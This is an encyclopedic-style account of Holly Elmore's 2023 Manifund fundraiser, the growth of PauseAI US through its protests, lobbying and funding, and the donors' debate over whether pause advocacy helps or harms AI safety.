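# Holly Elmore's Manifund fundraiser, PauseAI US and the debate over protest advocacy

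## The July 2023 proposal and what it raised

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded and runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI systems until their developers can show that the systems are safe. The organization grew out of a one-person project. In July 2023 Elmore asked for $85,000 on Manifund, a US charity and website where people publicly seek funding for projects, to spend six months building popular support for a moratorium. Her page was titled "Holly Elmore organizing people for a frontier AI moratorium" ("frontier" is the usual term for the most capable systems of the day). She received only a small part of the money.

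Elmore began a doctorate at Harvard in 2013 and helped run the university's effective altruism groups from 2014 to 2020. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it supplied much of the early money for AI safety. She then studied the welfare of wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In her Manifund proposal, she wrote that she had stopped believing in wild animal welfare as a cause and was ready to change causes when a pause in AI became a public topic. She wrote that some of her Harvard projects had worked and many had fizzled out, and she thought her colleagues would mostly thank her for keeping up with the paperwork and the activities fairs. She expected to play a similar anchoring role in a moratorium movement. She said she most lacked expertise in machine learning, though she doubted that the case for waiting depended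 on the technical details.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Work on existing systems could continue. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*), as well as Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and the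 historian Yuval Noah Harari (Future of Life Institute newsletter, March 2023).

Elmore took the word "pause" from the letter, but she has asked for an indefinite halt until development can safely resume, rather than six months. The polls that followed the letter impressed her more than its text. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that people in AI safety had stayed away from the public for years because they assumed that ordinary people could not follow the issue, and that a politician who heard about it would think them crazy and stop listening. Polls showing wide support for regulation undercut that assumption. She expected her colleagues to change their approach, but they were less keen than she had thought, and she ended up doing the work herself.

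Elmore's fundraising text cited polls in which just over half of the US public backed a pause. People who agree with a pollster's question during a burst of news coverage would not necessarily write to a senator about it, and her proposal was in effect a plan to get them to do so.

### How Manifund works

Manifund had just opened a "regranting" program when Elmore posted her request. In this model, a donor gives money to the charity and divides it among regrantors, who each decide which projects to support. The first round had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. The budgets totaled about $2 million, of which one anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million. Regrantors could approach projects directly. Anyone looking for money could also post a proposal for regrantors and ordinary donors to contribute to, much as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Manifund's staff checked that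 each grant was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission before releasing the money.

Nearly everything was public, including the proposal, the size of each grant, the regrantor's reasons and the comments, so Elmore had to argue for public protest in front of the people who doubted it. Her request appeared to suit Manifund, which was looking for AI safety and AI governance projects that needed between $1,000 and $200,000. Regrantors could support any cause.

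### From medium-information voters to legislation

Elmore wanted AI safety to have a kind of supporter it lacked. Environmentalism has scientists and lobbyists, but it also has many non-experts who grasp the main issues and fill its organizations and voting blocs. Elmore called such people "medium-information voters". They would need a message that survives repetition. She wanted to give them "Pause until it's safe" rather than alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. She called the slogan more fail-safe because a person who half understands it and repeats it badly is still unlikely to end up advocating anything harmful.

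She had several ideas for finding such people and keeping them: an online forum, press articles, demonstrations that would attract reporters, local political action, and what she called "stunts" for lack of a better word. Her example of a stunt was suing AI labs for building weapons of mass destruction. She had no worked-out program and did not claim to have one. She argued that her work was still worth funding because almost nobody had taken the argument for a moratorium to the public, so even her "first flailing steps" would help.

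The immediate target was the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as worth considering. Elmore thought that people who wanted to slow AI down were expected to justify interfering with progress. She wanted the labs to have to show that a product would be safe before they could continue. Much of the proposal depends on this reversal of the burden of proof. It also explains why she could leave out an end date, since a halt would last until the labs had made their case.

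The next step in the plan depended on elections, because politicians respond to voters. The labs had much easier access to politicians than safety advocates did, but an organized public would give the advocates another way to influence them, one that Elmore did not believe the companies could copy. Under the plan, enough public pressure would lead to laws that slowed or stopped the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work).

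The step from public opinion to political pressure looks like the weakest in Elmore's plan. She didn't estimate how many committed voters it takes to influence a legislator, or how many of the people who told pollsters they favored a pause would rank it above the economy or health care. Her confidence that companies could not build a public following of their own is also doubtful, because other industries have often paid for campaigns that look like grassroots movements. Still, somebody has to try the first step before anyone can learn much about the later ones, and $85,000 was a small amount to spend on trying it.

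### An inside game without an outside game

In a long comment under the proposal on Manifund (2023), Elmore explained why she thought the existing organizations would not do this work. She used a distinction from campaigning between an inside game, which seeks influence through access to officials and companies, and an outside game, which seeks it through public pressure. In animal welfare, The Humane League negotiates with food companies over matters such as cage size, and in her view it wins concessions because louder groups, PETA and Direct Action Everywhere, state the strongest version of their beliefs in public and act on it. She argued that AI safety was trying to play the inside game while nobody played the outside game, and so was often at the mercy of industry.

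Several people had told Elmore they were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked, because the companies might then stop cooperating with their organization or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. Such tests, known as evals, depended on access that the labs could withdraw. Elmore asked how good evals could ever be if their designers had to avoid annoying the labs, "who are holding all the cards". She wanted outside pressure to give testers and regulators more leverage.

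Elmore wanted the insiders to continue their work and thought their relationships with the labs were worth maintaining. She promised to stay close to the insiders so that she could supply whatever "pressure or permission" policymakers needed. But she complained that they had trained to do technical research or to write policy papers that nobody expected to be enacted, that many senior people still remembered when the public laughed at the subject, and that their strategies made them hesitate to ask for what they wanted. She thought the exposed position had to be taken by someone without ties to the labs, and she had no such ties herself.

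The testimony about fear of the labs is secondhand and anonymous, although it fits the incentives Elmore described. Her comparison with animal welfare is looser than she made it sound. The Humane League's campaigns also rely partly on publicly embarrassing brands, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from PETA's presence. There was also already some outside pressure in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had just appealed directly to the public with a letter, and Elmore herself called the result "extremely effective". But the letter produced a list of signatories, while she was proposing a group of people who would turn up repeatedly.

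### The budget

The money was almost entirely for one person's time and movements.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary for six months at the San Francisco Bay Area's cost of living, including about $10,000 in self-employment tax | $50,000 |
| Travel | $10,000 |
| Events, local transportation, bureaucratic fees and supplies | $10,000 |
| Buffer, which Elmore gave as 20 percent | $15,000 |
| Total | $85,000 |

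The budget had no line for staff, an office or advertising. Elmore wrote that she would use the six months to get her bearings, support other groups working on AI regulation, and "possibly found an org". Donors were therefore backing her judgment more than any particular activity.

### The harms she foresaw

Manifund's form asks applicants how their project could do active harm. Elmore named three possibilities, and her answers to them are not equally strong.

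Elmore considered hardware overhang the most serious technical objection to a moratorium. If a moratorium stops labs from training with more computing power while researchers keep improving algorithms, then when it ends or somebody breaks it, a developer can run several years of better algorithms on far more hardware at once. Capabilities would then jump instead of rising gradually, possibly too fast for society to respond. Elmore granted this but judged going without a moratorium to be more dangerous. She argued that alignment was not on track without more time, so a moratorium remained the best option she could see. She added that limits on algorithmic research, though harder to enforce, would become more thinkable once the idea of a moratorium was mainstream. Her position commits her to something stricter than a cap on computing power, because a cap alone would let the overhang build up.

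The next worry was that an extreme demand would make moderate ones less likely to succeed. Elmore replied that this was "not my model of social change" and that when one flank pushes on the Overton window, comparatively moderate proposals usually look more reasonable. She offered no evidence for this in the proposal, and donors continued to argue about it.

Finally, Elmore addressed the concern that public advocacy would undermine honest thinking. Some people in AI safety feared that once the field began to manage its public image, its members would start to believe what was useful to say. Elmore answered that a moratorium is simple enough to present with complete honesty, which she did not think was true of alignment. She conceded, however, that there "may still be many toxic effects" of bringing the issue into politics.

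### Charity law and the GoFundMe

Manifund is a 501(c)(3), a US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, the law bars it from taking part in election campaigns and limits how much it may lobby. Educating the public about an issue carries little legal risk, but urging people to press their representatives over a particular bill counts as lobbying. Manifund told its users that it did not permit donations to political campaigns and that it could veto any grant.

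On 7 July 2023 Elmore edited the proposal to list only activities a 501(c)(3) can fund. She noted in her change log that some of them might still count toward the limited lobbying the law allowed Manifund. Under the edited proposal, Manifund's money would not pay directly for campaigns or lobbying, but the goal was still public pressure for legislation. In her comment, Elmore still worried that the project was out of scope for Manifund, and she was discussing the question with its staff.

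A week later, Austin Chen (2023), a cofounder of Manifund, presented the proposal in *Manifund*, the site's weekly newsletter, as one of three favorites in need of money. Chen wrote that the team was still working out how far a 501(c)(3) could fund it, and that Elmore had meanwhile set up a separate GoFundMe for individual donors. Elmore gave a more casual reason for the GoFundMe, saying she had launched it "to see how well that goes". The charity's limits do not apply to money that individuals give to a person through a crowdfunding site, because it never passes through the charity, but the donors generally lose their tax deduction.

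The GoFundMe appeal, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, reflects that freedom. In it, Elmore wrote openly about letter-writing parties and helping people remember to call their senators. The page shows $7,356 raised from 33 donors toward a $10,000 goal.

### What the proposal raised

According to a third-party record of Manifund's data, the 2023 project raised $5,310, about 6 percent of the request. That would cover less than three weeks of the salary in Elmore's budget. The Manifund and GoFundMe appeals together raised $12,666, about 15 percent of what she had asked for on Manifund. At the time, she was living on a gift from a donor, Greg Colbourn, that covered two months of expenses.

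The next Manifund newsletter reported more than $600,000 in new commitments to 12 projects, none of them Elmore's. Over half of that sum, $310,000, went to Apollo Research, a new group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, and another $112,000 went to a six-month study of how structure forms inside neural networks. Donors giving their own money had put in a little over $35,000 across all the projects. Someone whose proposal the regrantors passed over could therefore hope to raise a few thousand dollars, which is roughly what Elmore got. No regrantor can have given her more than $5,310, out of budgets that started at $50,000.

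The legal doubt probably hurt her fundraising, since regrantors could not be sure that Manifund would approve a grant. Regrantors' preferences seem to have mattered at least as much. Most of the larger grants went to technical research, and Chen said that a prospective regrantor with expertise in moratorium advocacy was on Manifund's waiting list, but that Manifund did not yet have money to give them a budget. There was also skepticism about her chances of success. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman, who called himself a fan of Elmore, expected her to mostly fail because most advocacy does.

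The 2023 project raised $5,310, too little to pay one organizer for a month, so it alone did not finance what became PauseAI US. PauseAI US later returned to Manifund with its own fundraiser and raised $100,000, nearly twenty times as much.

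## From individual organizer to PauseAI US, 2023 to early 2025

Elmore lived in 2023 mostly on money from outside Manifund. Greg Colbourn's gift paid for two months. In a later appeal on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Elmore wrote that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had allowed her to leave her job. The donors were connected with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and did not need a tax deduction.

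The largest sum came from Lightspeed Grants, a program financed mainly by the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), through which Tallinn also gives, lists $88,900 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement" among Lightspeed's grants for the second half of 2023, with $69,900 of it in a first installment. That was slightly more than the $85,000 she had asked for on Manifund. Some large AI safety funders were therefore willing to pay for her work, although Manifund's regrantors had passed it over. They gave little to the cause as a whole. The same list includes $30,000 for Colbourn's own moratorium work and $20,000 for PauseAI, so the three grants came to about 1.4 percent of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended.

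### Meta, September 2023

PauseAI was then a few months old. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Elmore began by organizing protests in San Francisco.

Her first target was Meta, which lets the public download the weights of its language models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it, including to remove its safety measures. Meta cannot take back weights it has released. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), Elmore called on the company to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harms its models cause. The protest was set for 4 p.m. on Friday, 29 September, so that protesters could talk to employees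 on their way home, according to the press notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

Before the protest, a commenter on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* objected to the sentence "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe". He argued that existing models were not dangerous in the way that worried most AI safety people, and that a false alarm now would make later warnings less credible. He wanted Elmore to object to the policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might do. Elmore kept the sentence and replied that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be more so. The commenter also pointed out that she was accusing Meta of not being truly open source while demanding that it be less open. Elmore wrote "I am learning!" and removed that accusation where she could.

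Elmore had told commenters that even a dozen people would count as a success if the press came, since PauseAI's protests had each drawn fewer than ten and still got into *Wired* and the *Guardian*. By her count, 25 people came. She told The Inside View that she could barely handle the interest from reporters, and she suspected that many already had complaints about Meta and wanted an occasion to print them. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, used the protest as the focus of an article on open models. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* excerpts that article.

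### The October protest and what Elmore took from it

The second protest, on 21 October 2023, was part of an international day of action before the UK government's AI Safety Summit that November. A notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved by the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, announced protests in eight cities, though Elmore later said seven. Her group met in a San Francisco park in orange shirts and asked that the summit stay focused on safety and not shift toward promoting industry. The protest got less press than she expected. She guessed that reporters could more easily follow a dispute between protesters and a company than a show of solidarity about a meeting in another country, which was partly why she chose OpenAI's office for the next protest.

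By early 2024 she had also dropped the "stunts" of her original plan. In the interview with The Inside View, she ruled out disruptive action for PauseAI because one of the first groups in its field should be "unimpeachable". She still thought PETA-style stunts worked, but she wanted another organization to do them. She said her turnout had plateaued. Part of her aim was now to make jobs at AI companies less respectable, and a few people who often stood outside an office might be enough for that.

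### The OpenAI protest of February 2024

Elmore first planned the protest of 12 February 2024 as a general one against OpenAI, as the leading developer. According to the protest announcement, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on 10 January, and *Time* reported on 17 January that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. After this news, Elmore made refusing military clients the event's "small ask", alongside the "big ask" of a pause. The announcement invited people to tell OpenAI "Stop working with the Pentagon!" and argued that nobody could trust a company that changed its ethical and safety limits whenever they became inconvenient.

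In the first version, Elmore mistakenly wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that states the company's mission. OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, a set of rules for customers. She made the same mistake in her interview with The Inside View. Before the protest, she replaced the word, added a note to the announcement acknowledging the error, and told the protesters. She later wrote that she had spent hours tracking down the places where she or others had repeated it.

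Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, published his criticism the day after the protest. Mikhail Samin ran a website that argued for a moratorium, which Elmore had helped to edit, and he had attended the protest with a sign she had approved. He accepted that the "charter" error was honest and that she had corrected it. He objected to what remained:

- The announcement left out what the Pentagon work was. OpenAI had described a collaboration with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans.
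- It left out that the new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop weapons or harm people.
- It implied that the old policy had prevented OpenAI from working for the military. Samin argued that the policy covered only the public service and that OpenAI could always have signed a separate contract.

Samin wrote that three participants he spoke to the next day were surprised to learn these facts, though all three would gladly have come to a more general protest. He also reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they believed OpenAI was helping with military uses of AI. He thought organizers should want people to become more willing to attend as they learn more, and that the opposite had happened here. Otherwise, he thought the protest had gone mostly well.

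Elmore replied in the comments that she had not expected readers to assume the work involved weapons, and that she and her proofreaders perhaps knew the story too well to see how a newcomer would read it. She wrote that she had kept the military demand because she opposed any work with armed forces and saw cybersecurity as a first step toward more of it. She agreed that she should have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy once she knew that only the usage policy had changed. She said she had rushed to fix the one word and had not reread the whole text with the correction in mind. But she called the accusation of deception "extremely hurtful and uncalled for".

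They also disagreed about what they had said to each other in private. Elmore wrote that she had told Samin a few weeks before the protest that she had made her decisions and needed no more of his input. Samin denied this. He quoted messages he had sent her at the end of January, warning that her phrase about taking the Pentagon as a client might mislead people who lacked the context, and he offered to let a third party read the whole exchange. Elmore replied that she had found his criticisms confusing and had thought he was mainly saying that cybersecurity work for the military was harmless. One commenter thought a misunderstanding was more likely than a lie by either of them.

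At first Samin left out Elmore's name and wrote that he was not accusing her personally, since the community as a whole had known the truth and let a misleading message go out. In later edits he named her and wrote that he had come to believe the organizers knew the message was misleading. A commenter named Jason had urged him to replace "deceptive" with "misleading", because deception requires intent. Jason found the announcement significantly misleading but offered no opinion on Elmore's motives.

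Jason's distinction fits the evidence well. Elmore conceded most of the factual criticism, and the announcement would have misled an ordinary reader with or without the word "charter". She also had the missing facts. Samin had warned her, and a listener had told her during the interview with The Inside View that OpenAI's work concerned cybersecurity and that the company still ruled out weapons. But none of this shows that she left the facts out to draw a crowd. Someone who objects to every military contract may see little point in describing a particular one. That makes the omission careless rather than dishonest, although it still left people without information they needed to decide whether to come.

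The affair lost her some goodwill among people who already agreed with her about the danger. A commenter who helps run LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He now worried that organizers would count his presence at a future event as support for some unrelated cause. He also sympathized with her for having scheduled a protest around a story that turned out to be partly wrong. Elmore ended by writing that more criticism was "a cost of doing business" in a visible role and that she would have to take it more calmly.

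### A legal organization

During these months Elmore was setting up PauseAI US as an organization separate from Meindertsma's group, PauseAI. She gave lobbying law as the main reason, since lobbying happens mostly within national borders and an American charity has to follow American limits on it. In late 2024 PauseAI US had three full-time employees. PauseAI had none and relied on volunteers, and Meindertsma wanted to pay them stipends.

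Foundations generally give to charities, not individuals, so Elmore needed charity status before she could ask them for money. She applied, but the process can take more than a year and a half. In the meantime, Manifund became her fiscal sponsor, receiving tax-deductible gifts on behalf of PauseAI US. She also applied to register a sister organization, PauseAI US Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without a fixed limit but whose donors get no tax deduction.

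The charity itself could do some lobbying. In a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, PauseAI US (2024) put the limit at roughly 20 percent of spending, under an optional rule that both it and Manifund had chosen. On a budget of a little under $300,000, that is less than $60,000. If the three employees earned about the same, each cost more than that, so the organization could not have employed a full-time lobbyist within the limit. Elmore expected the allowance to be enough for the time being.

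Elmore covered part of the early cost herself. In the same thread she wrote that she had not received her salary from before the organization formally existed, and had also gone without pay when it was short of money. The organization still owed her this money, and she was donating some of it back.

### Lobbying and the 2023 plan

Felix De Simone, the organizing director, took the work to Congress. He had met with about 60 state legislative offices while working on environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, and both legislatures passed the bills he was promoting. He started in Washington in August 2024 and by November had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties, concentrating on committees that deal with science and technology. He planned to nearly double his pace and reach more than 50 others in the next six months, and to hold briefings for dozens of congressional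 staff.

De Simone reported in the PauseAI US thread that many offices had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI before he raised it, and that they were more receptive than one might expect, occasionally even to a pause. He presented a pause as "pro-safe innovation" and compared it to the regulation of aircraft and nuclear power. He spent much of his time arguing against a race with China. He told staff that advanced AI was a "doomsday device" that could end the world whoever built it, rather than a weapon for the country that built it first. He also told them that governments could verify a treaty by tracking chips and detecting large training runs.

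These reports all come from the lobbyist himself, and a friendly meeting with a staff member is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. But the reports do show that the organization was doing what Elmore had proposed. The 2023 plan and the reports of late 2024 compare as follows.

| Proposed in July 2023 | Reported by November 2024 |
|---|---|
| An online forum for supporters | A chat server on Discord |
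| Demonstrations that attract reporters | Protests aimed at Meta, the UK summit and OpenAI, with another set for 22 November |
| Local political action | Workshops where members of the public wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill |
| Suing AI labs | An offer to serve as plaintiff in suits that allied lawyers were preparing |
| Support for other groups | Work with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and with Gabriel Weil on a ballot measure to make AI developers liable for harm |
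| Public pressure that leads to laws slowing or stopping AGI | Meetings with 16 congressional offices |

The distance is greatest in the last row. In early 2024 Elmore said she wanted a bill in Congress that supporters could call their representatives about, and that "we're not there yet". The late-2024 fundraiser described the goal as an international treaty but added that the organization could do good without achieving one, because most of its benefit would probably come from moving the Overton window. That may be right, but it gave donors less to check, since many other things were moving public opinion about AI in the same period and nobody had measured what the protests added.

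### The late-2024 fundraiser

In November 2024 PauseAI US announced that it had money only until the end of the year. SFF had given it several "speculation grants", which the fund hands out before its main round is finished, but then gave it nothing in the main round. The tagline on Manifund was "SFF main round did us dirty!" Elmore wrote elsewhere that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, would not support the organization either, "for political reasons".

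In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) process, each "recommender" states how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software allocates the money by taking the recommenders in turn. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that the main track had six recommenders that year, that two specialized tracks had three each, and that a speculation grant guaranteed that an application could be evaluated. The whole round was expected to distribute $19.86 million, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024).

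A zero in the main round is hard to interpret because SFF may have deducted speculation grants from the final award, as its published rules for 2023 specified. If it did, the recommenders may have wanted to give PauseAI US nothing, or no more than it had already received in speculation grants. Elmore was still waiting for SFF's feedback when she asked the public for funding.

She published the organization's expected yearly costs.

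| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Events | $7,500 to $15,000 |
| Operating costs, including bookkeeping, software, insurance and payroll tax | about $24,000 |
| Total | about $292,000 to $299,000 |

She asked for $150,000, enough to run until the middle of 2025. In return she promised quarterly protests, monthly flyering and social events, at least two public events on lobbying, and a website that would let the group organize larger protests more often. Lee Green, a consultant and her newly hired director of operations, would take over administration so that Elmore could concentrate on strategy and fundraising. She wrote that if the appeal failed, the smallest possible PauseAI US would be her alone, paid enough to live in the Bay Area.

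The project's Manifund account, under the name PauseAI US, records twelve donations totaling exactly $100,000. The first eight brought in $3,750. Colbourn then gave $90,000 in the form of one bitcoin. Austin Chen of Manifund helped him transfer it in a way that avoided British capital gains tax, which Colbourn said let him give about 32 percent more. Michael Dickens gave $5,000. He had asked months earlier when the appeal would open, hoping to give before a Manifund matching program closed on 3 September. In the meantime, he had put $5,451 into a PauseAI project to pay volunteers.

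Without Colbourn, who had also supported Elmore in 2023, the fundraiser would have raised $10,000. The increase from the 2023 total therefore did not show that the number of people willing to donate had grown as much.

Chen explained in the comments that Manifund, as sponsor, took 5 percent of all donations to PauseAI US, wherever donors made them, because each was legally a gift to Manifund's charity. Other projects on the site paid no fee. On $100,000 the fee was $5,000, and the remainder would cover a little under four months at the planned rate of spending.

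The project closed in early 2025, short of its target, because the tax authorities had granted PauseAI US its own charity status and it no longer needed a sponsor. The organization told donors that it would save on fees by raising money elsewhere.

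## The donors' argument over whether protest helps or harms

The argument began on 15 July 2023, in the comments on a Manifund newsletter that named Elmore's proposal as one of three favorites. Austin Chen had credited her with a "stellar track record" at Rethink Priorities and in Harvard's EA group. Elsewhere he had taken her GoFundMe as a sign that she had the initiative a movement organizer needs. Zach Stein-Perlman replied within the hour, calling this hagiography. He thought her published work at Rethink Priorities looked typical, doubted that Chen knew her Harvard work, and thought that launching a GoFundMe proved almost nothing.

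Chen asked what practical difference the disagreement made. He expected that if somebody funded Elmore, Manifund would be glad a year later. Stein-Perlman said he had objected only to how Chen presented the evidence. He expected Elmore to mostly fail, because most advocacy does, but agreed that Chen would probably still think the grant had been reasonable. These forecasts are compatible, because a donor can expect a project to fail and still fund it if success would be valuable enough and failure would lose only the money. Most of the later dispute was about those two conditions.

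One reader found Stein-Perlman's comment needlessly aggressive. Stein-Perlman answered that one-sided requests for money made him uncomfortable. Elmore took no offense and partly agreed with him. She thought it important to question the favorable impression people have of someone asking for grants, and she agreed that her research at Rethink Priorities had not been unusually impactful. Another reader of the Manifund post wrote that hype made a donation less likely, because there was no time to work out how much to discount the claims.

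### The case for giving

Greg Colbourn, who gave $90,000 to the 2024 appeal, wrote on the PauseAI US project page that humanity would survive the next five to ten years only if campaigns like this one won a global moratorium. He saw no theoretical progress on alignment, let alone practical progress, and was disappointed that the big funders still concentrated on it. "There's no point being rich when the world ends," he wrote, urging other millionaires to give similar amounts. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he put his combined gifts to PauseAI US and PauseAI at $180,000.

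Colbourn gave numbers that month in a forum thread, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee 2024), where he answered most of the objections. He put the chance of AGI within five years at 50 percent and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90 percent, for a combined risk of 45 percent. On those figures, even a slim chance of a moratorium is worth a great deal of money. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on such high estimates. If both chances were 10 percent, the combined risk would be 1 percent, and he pointed out that nobody would let any other industry impose a 1 percent risk of death on bystanders.

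Michael Dickens was less certain. In a 2024 comment about PauseAI on Manifund, he wrote that public advocacy was probably the best use of an additional dollar, because technical alignment research already had more money and was unlikely to succeed in time. He thought it was too early to tell whether PauseAI was doing a good job, but considered it "a good EV bet". EV is expected value, the size of a payoff multiplied by its probability.

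Dickens set out the political half of his reasoning that November in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. He argued that rules that prevent extinction will cost AI companies money, so rules that the companies like will not be good enough. He therefore thought that advocates who let the companies write the rules were sure to fail, whereas those who fought the companies had some chance of success. He was 80 percent confident that it was better, at the margin, to work against the companies than with them, though he called his evidence weak, and it came mostly from episodes at OpenAI. For example, the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research but disbanded the team about a year later. He had spent only an hour or two on each organization he reviewed, and he disclosed that he knew people at PauseAI. Dickens (2025) reported in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that his priorities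 had mostly stayed the same.

A donor named Jason gave a different reason. He suspected that public advocacy had so little money partly because of potential funders' ideology. He liked PauseAI's willingness to talk about mass job losses, which voters understand more easily than extinction, even if some funders would rather it didn't. He increased his gift when PauseAI US led all the groups working on existential risk in the EA Forum's "donation election", a vote among the forum's users. He saw this broad support as complementing the large gifts from Colbourn and Dickens, but a vote on the EA Forum shows breadth of support within effective altruism and is poor evidence of the wider appeal he cared about.

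### Whether a pause is worth its price

Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor in 2023, could have funded Elmore but did not do so on any large scale. In Eevee's thread, he argued that almost any regulation slows AI down. He said a pause alone brings only that delay, while rules such as a chip registry, mandatory tests for dangerous abilities and security standards for model weights also bring some further benefit. Colbourn replied that none of those rules matter unless they halt development when a model crosses a red line.

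Another commenter, Yanni Kyriacos, pointed out that Abramovitch was arguing against a policy, not the organization. The distinction matters to donors because PauseAI US expected most of its benefit to come from making milder measures easier to pass. Donors who dislike a pause could still fund the campaign for that reason if they believed that a radical demand helps moderate ones.

Matthew Barnett objected to the delay itself because he expected AI to bring faster growth and better medicine, so each year of waiting would mean more deaths. He would oppose a five-year delay that cut existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points. He might campaign loudly for one that cut it by 10 points, but he found an effect of that size implausible. Colbourn called this the crux and said that a pause would reduce the risk by at least 10 percent, probably much more. Søren Elverlin also believed the reduction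 would be about 10 points. Neither explained in that discussion how he had reached his figure.

A rough calculation can compare Barnett's two numbers. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, a five-year delay would let 300 million people die, or just under 4 percent of the people now alive. Even on this very generous view of AI's benefits, a five-year pause that lowered the risk of extinction by 4 percentage points would be expected to save about as many people now alive as it let die. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the pause. Matrice Jacobine, who was otherwise a critic of PauseAI, quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point outweighs a delay of ten million years. Barnett rejected such reasoning because forecasts become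 less reliable the further ahead they reach.

These arguments concern the value of a pause if one happens, but a donor also needs to know how much a gift changes the odds of one. In the question-and-answer thread with PauseAI US, one commenter suggested a bet on whether PauseAI could convince an outside judge that it had cut existential risk by half a basis point (0.005 percentage points) within five years. Someone replied that this would be a waste of time because few testable predictions would get at what donors disagreed about. That is probably right, but it leaves donors with few ways to find out if they were wrong.

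Abramovitch also claimed that PauseAI's position makes sense only to people who think extinction is extremely likely. Elmore is a counterexample, since she wrote in the same thread that she was less pessimistic than Colbourn, that her organization had no official estimate of the risk or the timing, and that she would consider AI the most important issue even if the odds were lower.

### Polarization and looking foolish

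A questioner in the PauseAI US thread worried that public advocacy would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, and asked what the organization was doing to prevent it. PauseAI US replied that it was "avowedly bipartisan" and would protest and lobby in the same way whoever held office, but its reply included no specific safeguard against polarization. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and the organization argued that a harder audience was a reason to stay in Washington. It also wrote that effective altruists tend to abandon a cause once it involves a contest with an opponent, although politics consists of such contests.

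Chen himself had doubts by January 2025. Remmelt Ellen was raising money on Manifund for AI Safety Camp, a research training program he helps run, and Chen hesitated over the camp's few "stop/pause" projects. Ellen quoted him as disliking "the polarization that the stop/pause framework introduces" and saying that, if he had to choose a side, he might well decide that "AGI sooner would be good". Chen offered the camp a donation anyway. He was discussing the camp, not Elmore, but his offer shows that someone could help finance pause advocacy without agreeing with it.

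Ellen asked whether the polarization came from the idea of a pause or from the way people pursued it. He argued that a slowdown gives alignment researchers more time, so they have no reason to feel attacked by it. He thought the tension arose where those researchers were helping AI companies. This answers the worry about a split within AI safety but not the worry about a split between Republicans and Democrats, which is more dangerous for a group that needs votes in Congress.

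Two people in Eevee's thread described how a campaign could leave its own cause worse off. Tao wrote that in politics a badly fought campaign can do more damage than not campaigning. David T wrote that the AI industry has more money and better connections, and may lobby harder in response to a visible threat. He added that the incoming administration saw partisan advantage in rejecting talk of doom. Colbourn asked which other campaigns for a global moratorium PauseAI could be harming. That is a fair reply about rival pause campaigns, but Tao and David T were also thinking of damage to moderate regulation, which plenty of groups were working on.

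Abramovitch objected to how PauseAI's protesters behaved. He called the protests "juvenile stunts" that made the whole field look unserious, and said that protesters had called Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic evil. Asked for evidence, he linked to a video. Elverlin noted that nobody in it said so, and Abramovitch conceded that he might have misremembered. The protesters had chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were reckless. Abramovitch maintained that he was "directionally correct". Ben West thought "reckless" was a mild word for a protest and could easily imagine a successful movement using it. The exchange weakened Abramovitch's example more than his general point, which was about how indifferent onlookers react. Neither he nor West had any data on that.

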